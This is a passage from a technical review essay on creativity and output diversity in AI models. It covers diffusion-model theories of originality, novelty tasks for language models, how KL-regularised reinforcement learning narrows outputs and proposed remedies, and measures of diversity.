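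The equations do need one input from the trained network, the size of the patches at each stage of generation, and they cover only convolutional networks. Many image models add self-attention, which lets any part of a picture influence any other. For one such network, the median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for the formula that only copies. The network often seemed to turn the predicted mosaic into a more coherent object. Long-range information can therefore repair some of the mistakes without making the model copy.

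### What keeps trained networks from copying

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) dispute whether the network's design prevents copying. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, they argue that the locality comes from the training pictures. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar colours, so a good estimate of one pixel relies mostly on those around it. The researchers found similar locality in a transformer, a type of network whose attention layers can draw on the whole picture.

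They also added a letter W in a random colour to each training photograph. This made the pixels in the W vary together, and a convolutional network trained on these photographs came to rely on a W-shaped region, much of it far from the pixel it was estimating. The network's design had not changed, so the data must have caused the difference.

Lukoianov and colleagues then replaced the square patches in Kamb and Ganguli's equations with regions calculated from the correlations between pixels. On the photographs of everyday objects, this raised the average r² from 0.30 to 0.59. A simple linear filter scored 0.41, higher than the original equations, and a second network trained from a different random start scored 0.85. Kamb and Ganguli had reported about 0.90 for their equations on the same collection. The two teams tested different networks and summarised the results differently, but the gap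 between 0.30 and 0.90 is large enough to suggest that the original theory's accuracy depends heavily on the set-up.

In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) reply to both sides. They trained several versions of one convolutional network on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and started each from the same noise. Most versions differed from the standard one in a single setting, such as the number of pooling layers, which shrink the picture inside the network and so widen the area that affects each pixel.

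| Version of the network | What it produced |
|---|---|
| Standard, with three pooling layers | Fairly realistic new faces |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training faces |
| Two pooling layers | Badly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels (less capacity) | Blurred faces |
| Edges that wrap around | Pictures that ignored where features belong |

The data were the same throughout, so their statistics can't be the whole explanation. The size of the visible area can't be either, because it was the same in the standard version and the last two. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model works well only when the network's design suits the source of the pictures.

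The length of training matters too. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 faces. The networks began to produce good new faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. They began to copy training faces later, after roughly 300 steps per face in the set. With 1,024 faces, the network therefore produces good faces that are not copies between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps. This period lengthens as the training set grows, and with enough data a network of a given size can't memorise the set at all.

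At first, the loss fell almost equally on the training faces and on faces held back for testing. Later it kept falling on the training faces but rose on the others. So originality is a failure to meet the training objective, as Kamb and Ganguli describe it, only when that objective is measured on the finite training set. A network that stops training before it copies those faces can be closer to the distribution the faces came from than one that trains for longer.

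### Extending the theory to separate symbols

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) extends Kamb and Ganguli's theory from continuous data, such as the colours in the experiments above, to data made of tokens, such as text. In one kind of discrete diffusion, noise either leaves each token unchanged or replaces it with a random one from the vocabulary. A model that reaches the exact optimum again copies its training examples. In numerical checks with small vocabularies, more than 98.8% of the tokens in every run matched the nearest training example.

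Locality and equivariance again turn copying into patch matching. Each token in a training patch that differs from the noisy patch divides the training patch's weight by 1 + αK/(1 − α), where K is the number of possible tokens. With K = 2 and α = 0.5, each mismatch divides the weight by 3. At α = 0.9, when little noise remains, the divisor is 19, so the closest patches dominate.

Bechara and colleagues tested the formula on pictures with their colours reduced to a few values. With eight values, the formula and a trained network agreed on the most likely token 92% of the time for 3 × 3 pixel patches, but 82% of the time for 7 × 7 patches. The larger patches are harder because there are about 10⁴⁴ possible ones, compared with about 134 million 3 × 3 patches, so the training set contains almost none of the larger ones.

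A second kind of discrete diffusion hides tokens instead of scrambling them. Its exact optimum relies only on training patches that match every visible token, and is undefined if there are none. Trained networks can still make a prediction when no patch matches. Bechara and colleagues describe this behaviour by adding a number fitted to each network, which is less convincing than deriving it from the theory.

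Their experiments did not include text, and the theory does not cover attention, which most language models depend on. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* (2025) raises a similar problem for the original theory, since language models also appear creative but don't rely on locality and equivariance. The physicist Giulio Biroli, one of Bonnaire's co-authors, told the magazine that the theory was "a very important part of the story" but not all of it.

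### Measuring originality in language models

It is hard to tell whether a language model's output is new when the model has trained on much of the internet, and people disagree about which outputs are good. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by inventing small tasks with exact rules and known training sets. They scored a model on the share of its outputs that were coherent (followed the rules), unique and absent from the training set:

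score = (number of different outputs that are coherent and new) / (number of outputs)

Suppose that of a model's 1,000 outputs, 300 break the rules, 400 copy the training data, and 300 are valid and new. If only 200 of those last 300 are distinct, the score is 200/1,000, or 20%. The program in the earlier example, which kept printing one number absent from the training data, would score only 0.1% over 1,000 outputs, even though it never copies.

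There were four tasks:

- **Sibling discovery.** A hidden network links parents to their children. The model has to name two children of the same parent, followed by the parent.
- **Triangle discovery.** The model has to name three points in a hidden network that are all linked to one another.
- **Circle construction.** The model has to write a scrambled list of links that form a single loop. For example, C–D, A–B, D–A, B–C can be rearranged to run from A through B, C and D and back to A.
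- **Line construction.** This is the same task, except that the links form a chain with two ends.

In the two discovery tasks, the prompt does not contain the network, so a model has to combine links it learned during training. Nagarajan and colleagues compare sibling discovery to a pun about spies wearing sneakers, where the last word connects two words that seem unrelated. The construction tasks require a new arrangement. An output that reuses an arrangement from the training set and only changes the letters counts as a copy.

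### The shortcut in next-token training

The simplest way to produce a sibling example is to choose a parent and then pick two of its children. A learner that did this would only need to learn which children belong to which parent. If there are m parents with n children each, that is m × n links, or 5,000 for 100 parents with 50 children each.

Next-token training makes it hard for a model to learn to choose the parent in advance. The parent comes last in each example, so when the model has to predict it, both children are already in the text and the model can look up the parent they share. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that networks learn this shortcut quickly, and that the examples then provide no further pressure to choose a parent in advance.

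The model must still predict the second child, but now from the first child alone. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, it would have to see the pairs themselves to learn which children appear together. The number of examples needed then grows with m × n², which is 100 × 50 × 50 = 250,000 in the example above, or fifty times as many.

That example has only 245,000 valid outputs if the two children must be different. A learner that needed about 250,000 examples would have seen a large share of the valid outputs before it learned the rule, leaving few new ones to produce.

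The calculation describes a learner that memorises pairs. A better learner could need less data because it could infer some relationships. For instance, if a child appears with one sibling in one example and with another sibling in a second, all three must have the same parent. Nagarajan and colleagues present the result as inefficient learning rather than an impossibility, and expect the disadvantage to shrink with more data.

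The objective itself also allows new outputs, since a model that matched the source would produce all 245,000 valid outputs equally often. The difficulty is matching the source from a limited number of examples.

*Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, argues that next-token prediction biases models towards "safe" continuations, and suggests the training methods of Nagarajan and colleagues as a possible remedy. But their models failed mainly by copying, which is a different problem from preferring safe, typical outputs. Every valid output in their tasks is equally likely under the source, so no valid output is more typical than another.

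### Predicting several tokens at once

Nagarajan and colleagues compared next-token training with two alternatives. In teacherless training, the model predicts every token of an example from the prompt alone, without seeing the earlier correct tokens. This removes the shortcut, because the model can no longer infer the parent from the children. The researchers combined this objective with ordinary next-token training. The second alternative was a text diffusion model, which starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps.

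Adding teacherless training to Gemma, a Google model with two billion parameters, raised its scores on all four tasks and nearly quintupled them on the two discovery tasks. The diffusion model, with about 90 million parameters, scored up to five times as high as a next-token model of similar size. Teacherless training helped models of that size much less, and sometimes not at all, probably because the teacherless objective is hard for small models to learn.

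Most of the improvement on the discovery tasks came from less copying. On the construction tasks, however, the small diffusion model scored higher than the next-token model despite copying slightly more. On some tasks, every method still fell well short of a sufficiently diverse model.

The benefit was much smaller on ordinary text. Nagarajan and colleagues trained GPT-2 models to summarise news articles and had them write five summaries of each. Among summaries of equal quality, those from the larger models with teacherless training were slightly more varied on one collection of articles, but the difference wasn't always noticeable on a second. Summaries are a weak test of originality because a good one has to stay close to the article.

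### Adding randomness before the model starts

The same study tested seed-conditioning, another way of getting varied outputs. The researchers put an unrelated string of random characters before each training example. To generate an output, they gave the trained model a new random string and let it continue. Temperature sampling instead introduces randomness as the model chooses each token.

Even greedy decoding produced varied and original outputs with seeds, because the seed changes the input each time. Longer seeds worked better. In the Gemma experiments, temperature sampling without seeds scored close to zero because the outputs had collapsed.

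Nagarajan and colleagues do not know why meaningless strings have this effect. One of their suggestions is that a model without a seed has to account for every possible plan at once, such as all 100 parents in the sibling task, to calculate the right probabilities for the next token. A seed might fix one parent from the start, so that the model can generate children to match.

Part of seed-conditioning's advantage came from the sampling settings. In the small GPT-2 models, it beat temperature sampling on the two discovery tasks only when the software limited each choice to the 50 most likely tokens. This limit is a default setting that may also have affected Wu and Farnia's measurements. It does not explain the results for Gemma, which the researchers ran without the limit, or for the construction tasks, which used fewer than 50 different tokens. Seed-conditioning also requires special training,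 did not help the diffusion model, and was not tested on realistic text in this study.

*Multiple Token Divergence* (Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025) proposes another alternative to temperature. The method compares the model's predictions with those of a small add-on module that does much less computation. It can favour tokens that are likely according to the full model but unlikely according to the module. It can also hold entropy constant, changing which tokens are favoured without spreading the probabilities more widely. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that some tasks may need these less obvious tokens, while others go better with the simpler ones.

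### Which kinds of novelty these results reach

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden divided creativity into combinational, exploratory and transformative kinds. Combinational creativity connects familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as in a pun or an analogy. Sibling and triangle discovery are simple versions of it. Kamb and Ganguli's mosaics also combine familiar parts, though matching patches requires much less planning than finding a connection between ideas.

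Exploratory creativity produces something new within an existing set of rules, such as a new puzzle or a new consequence of a scientific theory. The circle and line tasks are small examples. *CreativeBench* (2026) tests this kind of creativity in computer programming. In one problem, the model must find the largest number of hamburgers that someone can make without using binary search, a standard method that repeatedly halves the range of possible answers. The strategy it uses instead may be unusual for the problem but still appear in the training data, so success is clearer evidence of flexibility than of originality.

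Transformative creativity changes the rules, so that ideas that made no sense before become possible. Nagarajan and colleagues did not study it, and their score could not detect it, because the score treats outputs that break the rules as incoherent and gives them no credit. They also acknowledge that their tasks cover only some of the skills creativity requires, and that many real creative problems go beyond the kind of examples a model has trained on. In *Visual General Intelligence* (2026), their co-author Aditi Raghunathan calls for similar tests of image models, also based on combinational and exploratory creativity.

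Neither these small experiments nor the theory of a perfect fit sets an upper limit on what larger AI systems can discover in science and mathematics. Under that theory, the answer depends on what counts as the source. If the source is the kind of text that people have written so far, a transformative idea may have almost no probability. If it includes whatever people might write next, a model that matched it would produce such ideas about as rarely as people do.

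## Why reward training favours typical answers

Pretraining heavily penalises a model that fails to cover part of its data, but reinforcement learning does not. It scores only what the model produces, so a good answer that the model never gives has no effect on its score. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. Some researchers have concluded that this penalty prevents collapse, while others have concluded from the same formula that the combined objective is designed to produce it.

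### The formula for the best possible model

Let π_ref(y) be the probability of answer y under the reference model, π(y) its probability under the model in training, and R(y) its reward. Training maximises the average reward minus the penalty:

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. (KL divergence uses natural logarithms, written ln, in this section, which only changes its units.) Since R(y) equals β ln exp(R(y)/β), the two terms merge:

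J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β))]

Dividing the expression under π(y) by its total over all answers, Z, turns it into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective is then

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Training cannot change Z, so J is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens when the trained model equals π*. Under π*, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(R(y)/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one.

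### When the penalty preserves variety

Korbak and Perez interpret this formula as Bayesian inference, which updates beliefs using evidence. The reference model supplies the starting beliefs, and the reward acts as the evidence. They argue that the collapse caused by training without a penalty would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In their view, training can preserve a model's fluency and diversity because the penalty makes the original distribution part of the goal.

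Their account works best when every answer is either right or wrong, with a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose a reference model gives right answer A 9% of the time, right answer B 1%, and wrong answers 90%. At β = 0.23, the best possible model is right about 90% of the time. As β approaches zero, A's share approaches 90% and B's approaches 10%. Dymetman (2026, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*) calls this limit the filtered model, because it is the reference model with its wrong answers removed. In this ideal case, training removes only errors, which is consistent with the rival claim.

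### How small differences in reward become large ones

The picture changes when rewards vary. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compared the probabilities of two answers under the best possible model. Z cancels out, leaving

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1, so two answers that start at 90% and 10% stay at 9 to 1, whatever the strength of the penalty β.

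When two answers earn different rewards, the gap has an exponential effect on their relative likelihood. If they start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 more, then at β = 0.01 it becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the ratio exceeds 10⁴³. Yet a reward gap of 0.1 may mean very little. In one of their experiments, average rewards ran from about 11 to 16, so 0.1 was less than 1% of a typical score.

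So mode collapse can occur even when every answer keeps some probability, because an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula but concludes that, because no answer's probability falls to zero, the penalty prevents mode collapse.

The formula does not always favour the typical answer. The table shows what happens if the answer that starts at 10% scores 0.1 higher than the one that starts at 90%.

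| β | Answer that started at 90% | Answer that started at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.05 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.02 | 6% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 0.04% | 99.96% |

The two answers are equally likely at β = 0.1/ln 9, or about 0.046. Both remain common only near that value, so β mostly determines which answer dominates in this situation. In a simulation with rewards of 0.75 and 1, GX-Chen and colleagues predicted that the preferred answer would switch at β = 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

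Their conclusion that the objective is "designed" to collapse also depends on a strict definition of diversity. They count a distribution as diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. By that standard, a model that gives two right answers in a 9 to 1 ratio may fail, even if people give them in the same ratio. When the answers have equal rewards, their result shows that training preserves an imbalance already present in the starting model rather than creating one.

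### Why reversing the penalty does not equalise answers

The usual penalty is a reverse KL divergence. Since pretraining minimises forward KL, reversing the penalty seems an obvious remedy. The objective becomes

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β KL(π_ref‖π)

Setting its derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to one, gives a different best model:

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

Here Λ is a constant, slightly above the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Two answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so a 9 to 1 ratio between their probabilities again stays 9 to 1.

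Unequal rewards concentrate probability less under this formula. With two equally likely answers, a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.01, the ratio is about 20 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1. It rises to about 200 to 1 at β = 0.001. The two versions of β aren't directly comparable, but the forward penalty concentrates probability more gradually as β falls. Coverage still depends mostly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities, which is the main conclusion of GX-Chen and colleagues. The forward penalty pulls the model towards the reference distribution, but the reward still pulls it elsewhere, so the combined objective does not behave like pretraining.

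*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) takes the opposite view and blames the reverse KL divergence for much of the lost variety. According to Dymetman, the study found that other divergences improved accuracy on both single and repeated attempts. The findings are compatible if the choice of divergence affects how real, imperfect models train, even when it wouldn't make a perfect model's answers equally likely.

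### Changing the reward instead

GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting the reward so that the best possible model gives all good answers the same probability. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the answers above it, the method picks the one that is most probable under the reference model, called the anchor, z. Every good answer y then receives the reward

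R(z) + β (ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y))

Substituting this into the formula for π* cancels π_ref(y), so every good answer ends up as likely as the anchor. The bonus can be tiny. If two right answers start with probabilities of 90% and 10%, each has a reward of 1, and β = 0.01, raising the rarer answer's reward to 1.022 makes them equally likely.

MARA gives the largest bonuses to the answers that are least likely under the reference model, so if a faulty reward model scores nonsense highly, MARA amplifies the mistake. It also equalises the probabilities of exact strings of text, so an idea with many possible wordings still gets more probability than an idea with few. And it can only raise the reward of answers that appear during training.

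In the simplest test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to print 1 or 2, with equal reward for each. Under ordinary training, all but one run ended up printing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. With MARA, many runs printed both numbers about equally often.

A second test used a chat model with 1.7 billion parameters. GRPO and RLOO are standard reinforcement learning methods, and MARA has two versions, one with a reverse penalty and one with a forward penalty.

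| Training | Reward from a separate scoring model | Distinct kinds of answer | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

Forward MARA produced the most kinds of answer. The standard errors are about 0.25, so the reverse version's lead is not convincing. Neither version restored diversity of meaning. Ordinary training did little harm here, since it barely changed the number of distinct answers and made the wording more varied.

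In drug design, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than a leading method, but the number of clearly different structures among them did not rise consistently.

### Why training can narrow a model more than its objective requires

In the experiment with 1s and 2s, both answers earned the same reward, so according to the formula their ratio should have stayed where it started. Instead, nearly every run settled on one number, which the formula can't explain unless the starting model already printed 1 almost every time.

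Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how training proceeds. A model produces a common answer more often, so training reinforces that answer more often. In the simplest kind of model, with a single adjustable score per answer and no penalty, the ratio of two probabilities changes over time according to

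d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where a is the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the current average. Two right answers have the same a, but the commoner one has the larger p, so it pulls ahead.

This effect can be strong. In the earlier example, right answers A and B start at 9% and 1%, and the wrong answers, treated as a single outcome, start at 90%. Solving the equation gives a ratio of A to B of about 73 to 1 when the model is right 90% of the time, and about 240 to 1 when it is right 99% of the time. The filtered model would have kept the ratio at 9 to 1.

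A KL penalty adds a term that pulls the ratio back towards the 9 to 1 given by the formula for π*, so Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their equation holds regardless of KL penalties and that collapse is inevitable. But when β is small the pull is weak, and training may stop long before it has undone the drift. Dymetman found evidence of this in a small simulation, where even a model that could represent the filtered model collapsed when the penalty was weak. Starting from a solution trained with a stronger penalty substantially reduced the collapse.

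The remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose is to divide each answer's reward by how often the answer occurs in the current group of samples. Without a penalty, this has a balance point at which an answer's probability is proportional to its reward. They tested it on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have a known, finite collection of valid solutions:

| Puzzle | Valid solutions found with GRPO | With rewards divided by frequency |
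|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams | 16% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules for genetics | 10% | 61% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's, but the tasks suit the method unusually well because identical solutions are easy to count. Essays are almost never identical, so every essay in a group would have the same frequency, and the adjustment would have no effect unless someone first counted similar essays as the same.

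The results on molecules are harder to interpret. On one task, Sinha and colleagues report that the leading method found one good molecule and their own method found 1,478. GX-Chen and colleagues report that the same leading method found 5,433 on a task with the same name and threshold. The set-ups must have differed greatly, so the two remedies' results can't be compared.

Dymetman argues that collapse may also occur because the trained model cannot represent the filtered model. In a toy example, each output consists of three digits from 0 to 2 and is correct if the first and last digits match. The trained model chooses each digit based only on the previous one, so it cannot use the first digit when choosing the third. It can still always be correct by repeating the same digit. At β = 0.2, 97% of its outputs were 000, 111 or 222, and at β = 0.1, 97% were 000.

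The model's limits explain why it stopped producing the other six correct outputs, but not why it stopped producing 111 and 222. A model that produced 000, 111 and 222 in the same proportions as the reference model would also always be right, and would incur a smaller KL penalty than one that always produced 000. The last stage of the collapse therefore looks like a failure of optimisation rather than something the objective rewards.

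Dymetman recommends minimising forward KL with the filtered model as the target. This measures distance from the correct answers, whereas reversing the penalty measures distance from everything the reference model produces. Collecting correct outputs from the reference model and training on them as in pretraining can approximate this. In the toy example, however, the limited model closest to the filtered model by this measure was right only 39% of the time, barely better than the reference model's 35%. When a model can't represent all the correct answers, covering more of them can lead it to make many more mistakes.

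### Raters' preference for familiar text

So far, the reward has measured quality alone. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human ratings also reward familiarity. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge easily processed text as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues represent this "typicality bias" by adding a term to the reward:

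R(y) = R_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

R_true is the answer's real usefulness, and α is the strength of the bias. They use the base model's probability for a text as a measure of how typical it is. Substituting this reward into the formula for π* gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(R_true(y)/β)

If α/β = 2, the original probabilities are cubed, so two equally useful answers that start at 9 to 1 end at 729 to 1. An unbiased reward would leave them at 9 to 1, and MARA would make them equal if both cleared its threshold. Outputs narrow more than in the equal-reward case because training now amplifies the imbalance it inherits. A reward model that predicted the ratings perfectly would not prevent this, since the ratings themselves are biased. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that collecting more ratings would not remove the bias either.

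To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. They tested whether the answer that a base model found more probable also tended to get the higher helpfulness score. It did, and they estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. When the difference in probability between an answer and its alternative rose from one standard deviation below zero to one above, the answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness score rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

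These estimates can't be used directly in the exponent, because the formula uses the probability of a whole answer and the estimates are based on the average log-probability per token. For answers of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to 0.0057 for the whole answer. At β = 0.1, the exponent is then 1.06 rather than 6.7, and a ratio of 9 to 1 becomes about 10 to 1 instead of about 2.5 million to 1. Even if the bias is real, it may have little effect on long answers unless β is very small.

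It's also unclear how much of the measured preference is a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or relevance, and a base model may well give the clearer one a higher probability, in which case raters who prefer it are rewarding quality. *Verbalized Sampling* reports a broader check in which five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the model and the preference dataset. Chance would give 50%, so typicality predicts these preferences only weakly. A more direct test would remove the typicality term from the reward and retrain the model, but Zhang and colleagues leave correcting biased reward models to future work.

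Preference ratings can't explain every case of collapse, since text-davinci-002 reportedly collapsed without RLHF. Training on example answers can also raise or lower variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are more varied than the human data they should match, and that this kind of training can correct either too little or too much variety.

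### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy, verbalized sampling, that needs no retraining. In their example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same joke each time. With verbalized sampling, the user instead asks for five jokes and their probabilities in a single prompt. Even if the model always gives its most typical response, the user gets different jokes, because a typical list of five doesn't repeat the same one.

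They argue that the probabilities matter because items in a plain list count as equally likely, whereas a list with probabilities could reproduce the base model's distribution. Their proof shows only that this is possible, and it assumes that the model can report the probabilities accurately.

They tested the method on about nine models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and scored diversity from 0 to 100 by how much the outputs differed in meaning.

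| Task | One answer per request | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but asking for a plain list, without probabilities, produced 59% to 89% of the gain. In some tasks, the probabilities made a larger difference to human ratings. On a four-point scale of dissimilarity, raters gave stories 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities. For jokes, the plain list produced nearly all of the gain. Quality, as scored by another language model, fell by one to three points out of 100. A version that asked the model to reason first increased diversity further and improved the quality of poems.

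The extra variety helped in at least one practical test. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 mathematics problems with each method and used each set to train a smaller model. The smaller model's average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 27.2% before training. It fell to 26.1% after training on problems requested one at a time, but rose to 30.5% with plain lists and 32.7% with verbalized sampling.

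*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling had no consistent advantage over asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers per question from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers, while the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6%. Much of that difference came from where the instruction appeared. The plain request covered only 76.3% when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message.

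*UnpredictaBench* (2026) tested whether models could produce random values in the right proportions. Asking for ten values at a time generally helped, but asking for 35 partly reversed the gain. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models tested, usually did worse with lists than with single requests.

Prompting also recovers only part of the lost variety. By the measure in *Verbalized Sampling*, it recovered about two-thirds of a base model's diversity. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) combined the same prompt with resetting some of the model's layers to their values before post-training. On questions with many correct answers, this produced more variety than the prompt alone in all three model families tested, and most of the answers remained correct.

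## How much less varied model outputs are

If post-training favours typical answers, a model's outputs should be measurably less varied than they could be. Many researchers have tried to measure this loss of variety. Their results depend on how they define variety and on whether they compare the model with its base model, other models, human writers or a web search.

### What each measure counts

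The simplest measures count shared words. BLEU counts the short word sequences that two texts have in common, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. These measures detect copied phrases but miss paraphrases. "Time is a river" and "the hours flow past like water" have no words in common, so the measures score them as completely different, although they both compare time to flowing water.

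Other measures use embeddings, the lists of numbers that Wu and Farnia used to compare continuations. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is usually their cosine:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The cosine is 1 for identical texts and typically close to 0 for unrelated ones. It reflects a text's topic better than its exact content. In *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) give the example of "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory", which has a similarity of 0.94 to the same sentence with "not" added.

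The Vendi score is calculated from similarities like these and can have the same blind spot. For n outputs, it takes the eigenvalues λᵢ of the matrix of pairwise similarities, divided by n, and computes

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For two outputs with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 2 if the outputs are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The two contradictory sentences about Shannon would score 1.14, close to the score for identical outputs.

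Wright and colleagues instead count distinct claims. They use one language model to break each answer into separate claims and another to group the claims that imply each other. They then convert the entropy of the groups into an effective number of claims, the number of equally common claims that would give the same entropy.

This method distinguishes a claim from its negation, but it ignores style and counts false claims the same as true ones. It also depends on grouping claims accurately. In an automated check, the groups scored 4.17 out of 5 for coherence, and about 14% of the ungrouped claims should have been in a group.

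*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures of similarity with human judgment. Three people rated the similarity of each of 90 pairs of answers. Sentence-by-sentence embedding similarity correlated with the ratings for meaning at 0.61, BLEU at 0.54, and whole-answer embedding similarity at 0.42. Whole-answer embedding similarity correlated with the ratings for form, such as layout and length, at 0.14, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. In one pair, the embeddings had a similarity of 0.85, but people rated the answers' overall similarity 2 out of 5.

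The sample is too small to rank the measures with confidence. The researchers had also edited some answers to change their form but not their meaning, which would weaken any link between embeddings and form. The results are still a reason for caution, because most of the best-known evidence of collapse comes from whole-answer embeddings.

### Early evidence from OpenAI's models

Conjecture's 2022 post on text-davinci-002 drew attention to the problem. The post was wrong about how OpenAI had trained the model, but its observations still hold. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* then reported more collapse in that model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated samples, than in a model trained with RLHF. In some cases, RLHF models had higher entropy than base models.

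In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) studied each stage of training separately and reached a different conclusion. RLHF handled inputs unlike the training data better than fine-tuning on examples did, but it made outputs less diverse. Their comparison is more useful for finding a cause than one between OpenAI's public models, which could differ in ways that outsiders could not see.

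In *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, Hamilton (2024) studied 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and also found that successive versions of GPT-3 became less able to write as different kinds of author.

All these models are now obsolete. The early studies established that post-training could reduce variety, but they are a poor guide to how varied current models' outputs are.

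### Post-trained models compared with their base model

It is usually hard to say how varied a model's answers should be. West and Potts (2025) avoided this problem in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* by choosing some tasks with a known ideal. They compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

In the first task, the researchers asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7. By a standard statistical measure, their answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base model's. The base model also produced 7 more often than any other number, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing preference.

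Asking for ten numbers at once made the totals much more even. At the larger size, three of the post-trained versions came closer to an even spread than the base model did, but partly because they avoided repeats. A random list of ten numbers from this range most often contains three repeats, as did the base model's lists, while the post-trained models' lists most often contained none.

The models also played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to the probability of each of their moves. The program always played the move that beat the model's most likely move, so a predictable player would lose. In a version of hide-and-seek, the program searched the place where the model was most likely to hide. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the larger models.

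| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 71 |
| Base model | −15 | 51 |
| Trained on example answers (Tulu) | −21 | 6 |
| Also trained on preferences and by reinforcement learning (Tulu) | −34 | −34 |
| Meta's own post-trained version | −50 | −38 |

Training on example answers reduced variety much more in hide-and-seek than in rock-paper-scissors, and the later stages of training made the Tulu model more predictable in both games. Meta's version was sometimes almost certain to make a particular move. But even the base model didn't play fully at random, so post-training doesn't account for all of the predictability.

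In the last task, the larger base model and two post-trained versions each wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics, and people compared them. The base model wrote the winning poem for originality on all four topics, but never won for pleasantness and won only once for overall preference. Preference was more closely related to pleasantness than to originality, as one would expect if training on ratings teaches models to write agreeable, familiar text.

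Four topics are too few to support a general claim about creativity. The raters judged whether a poem seemed original, not whether anything like it appeared in the training data. The games are stronger evidence, but narrower, because choosing moves at random requires no ideas.

### Whether different models give the same answers

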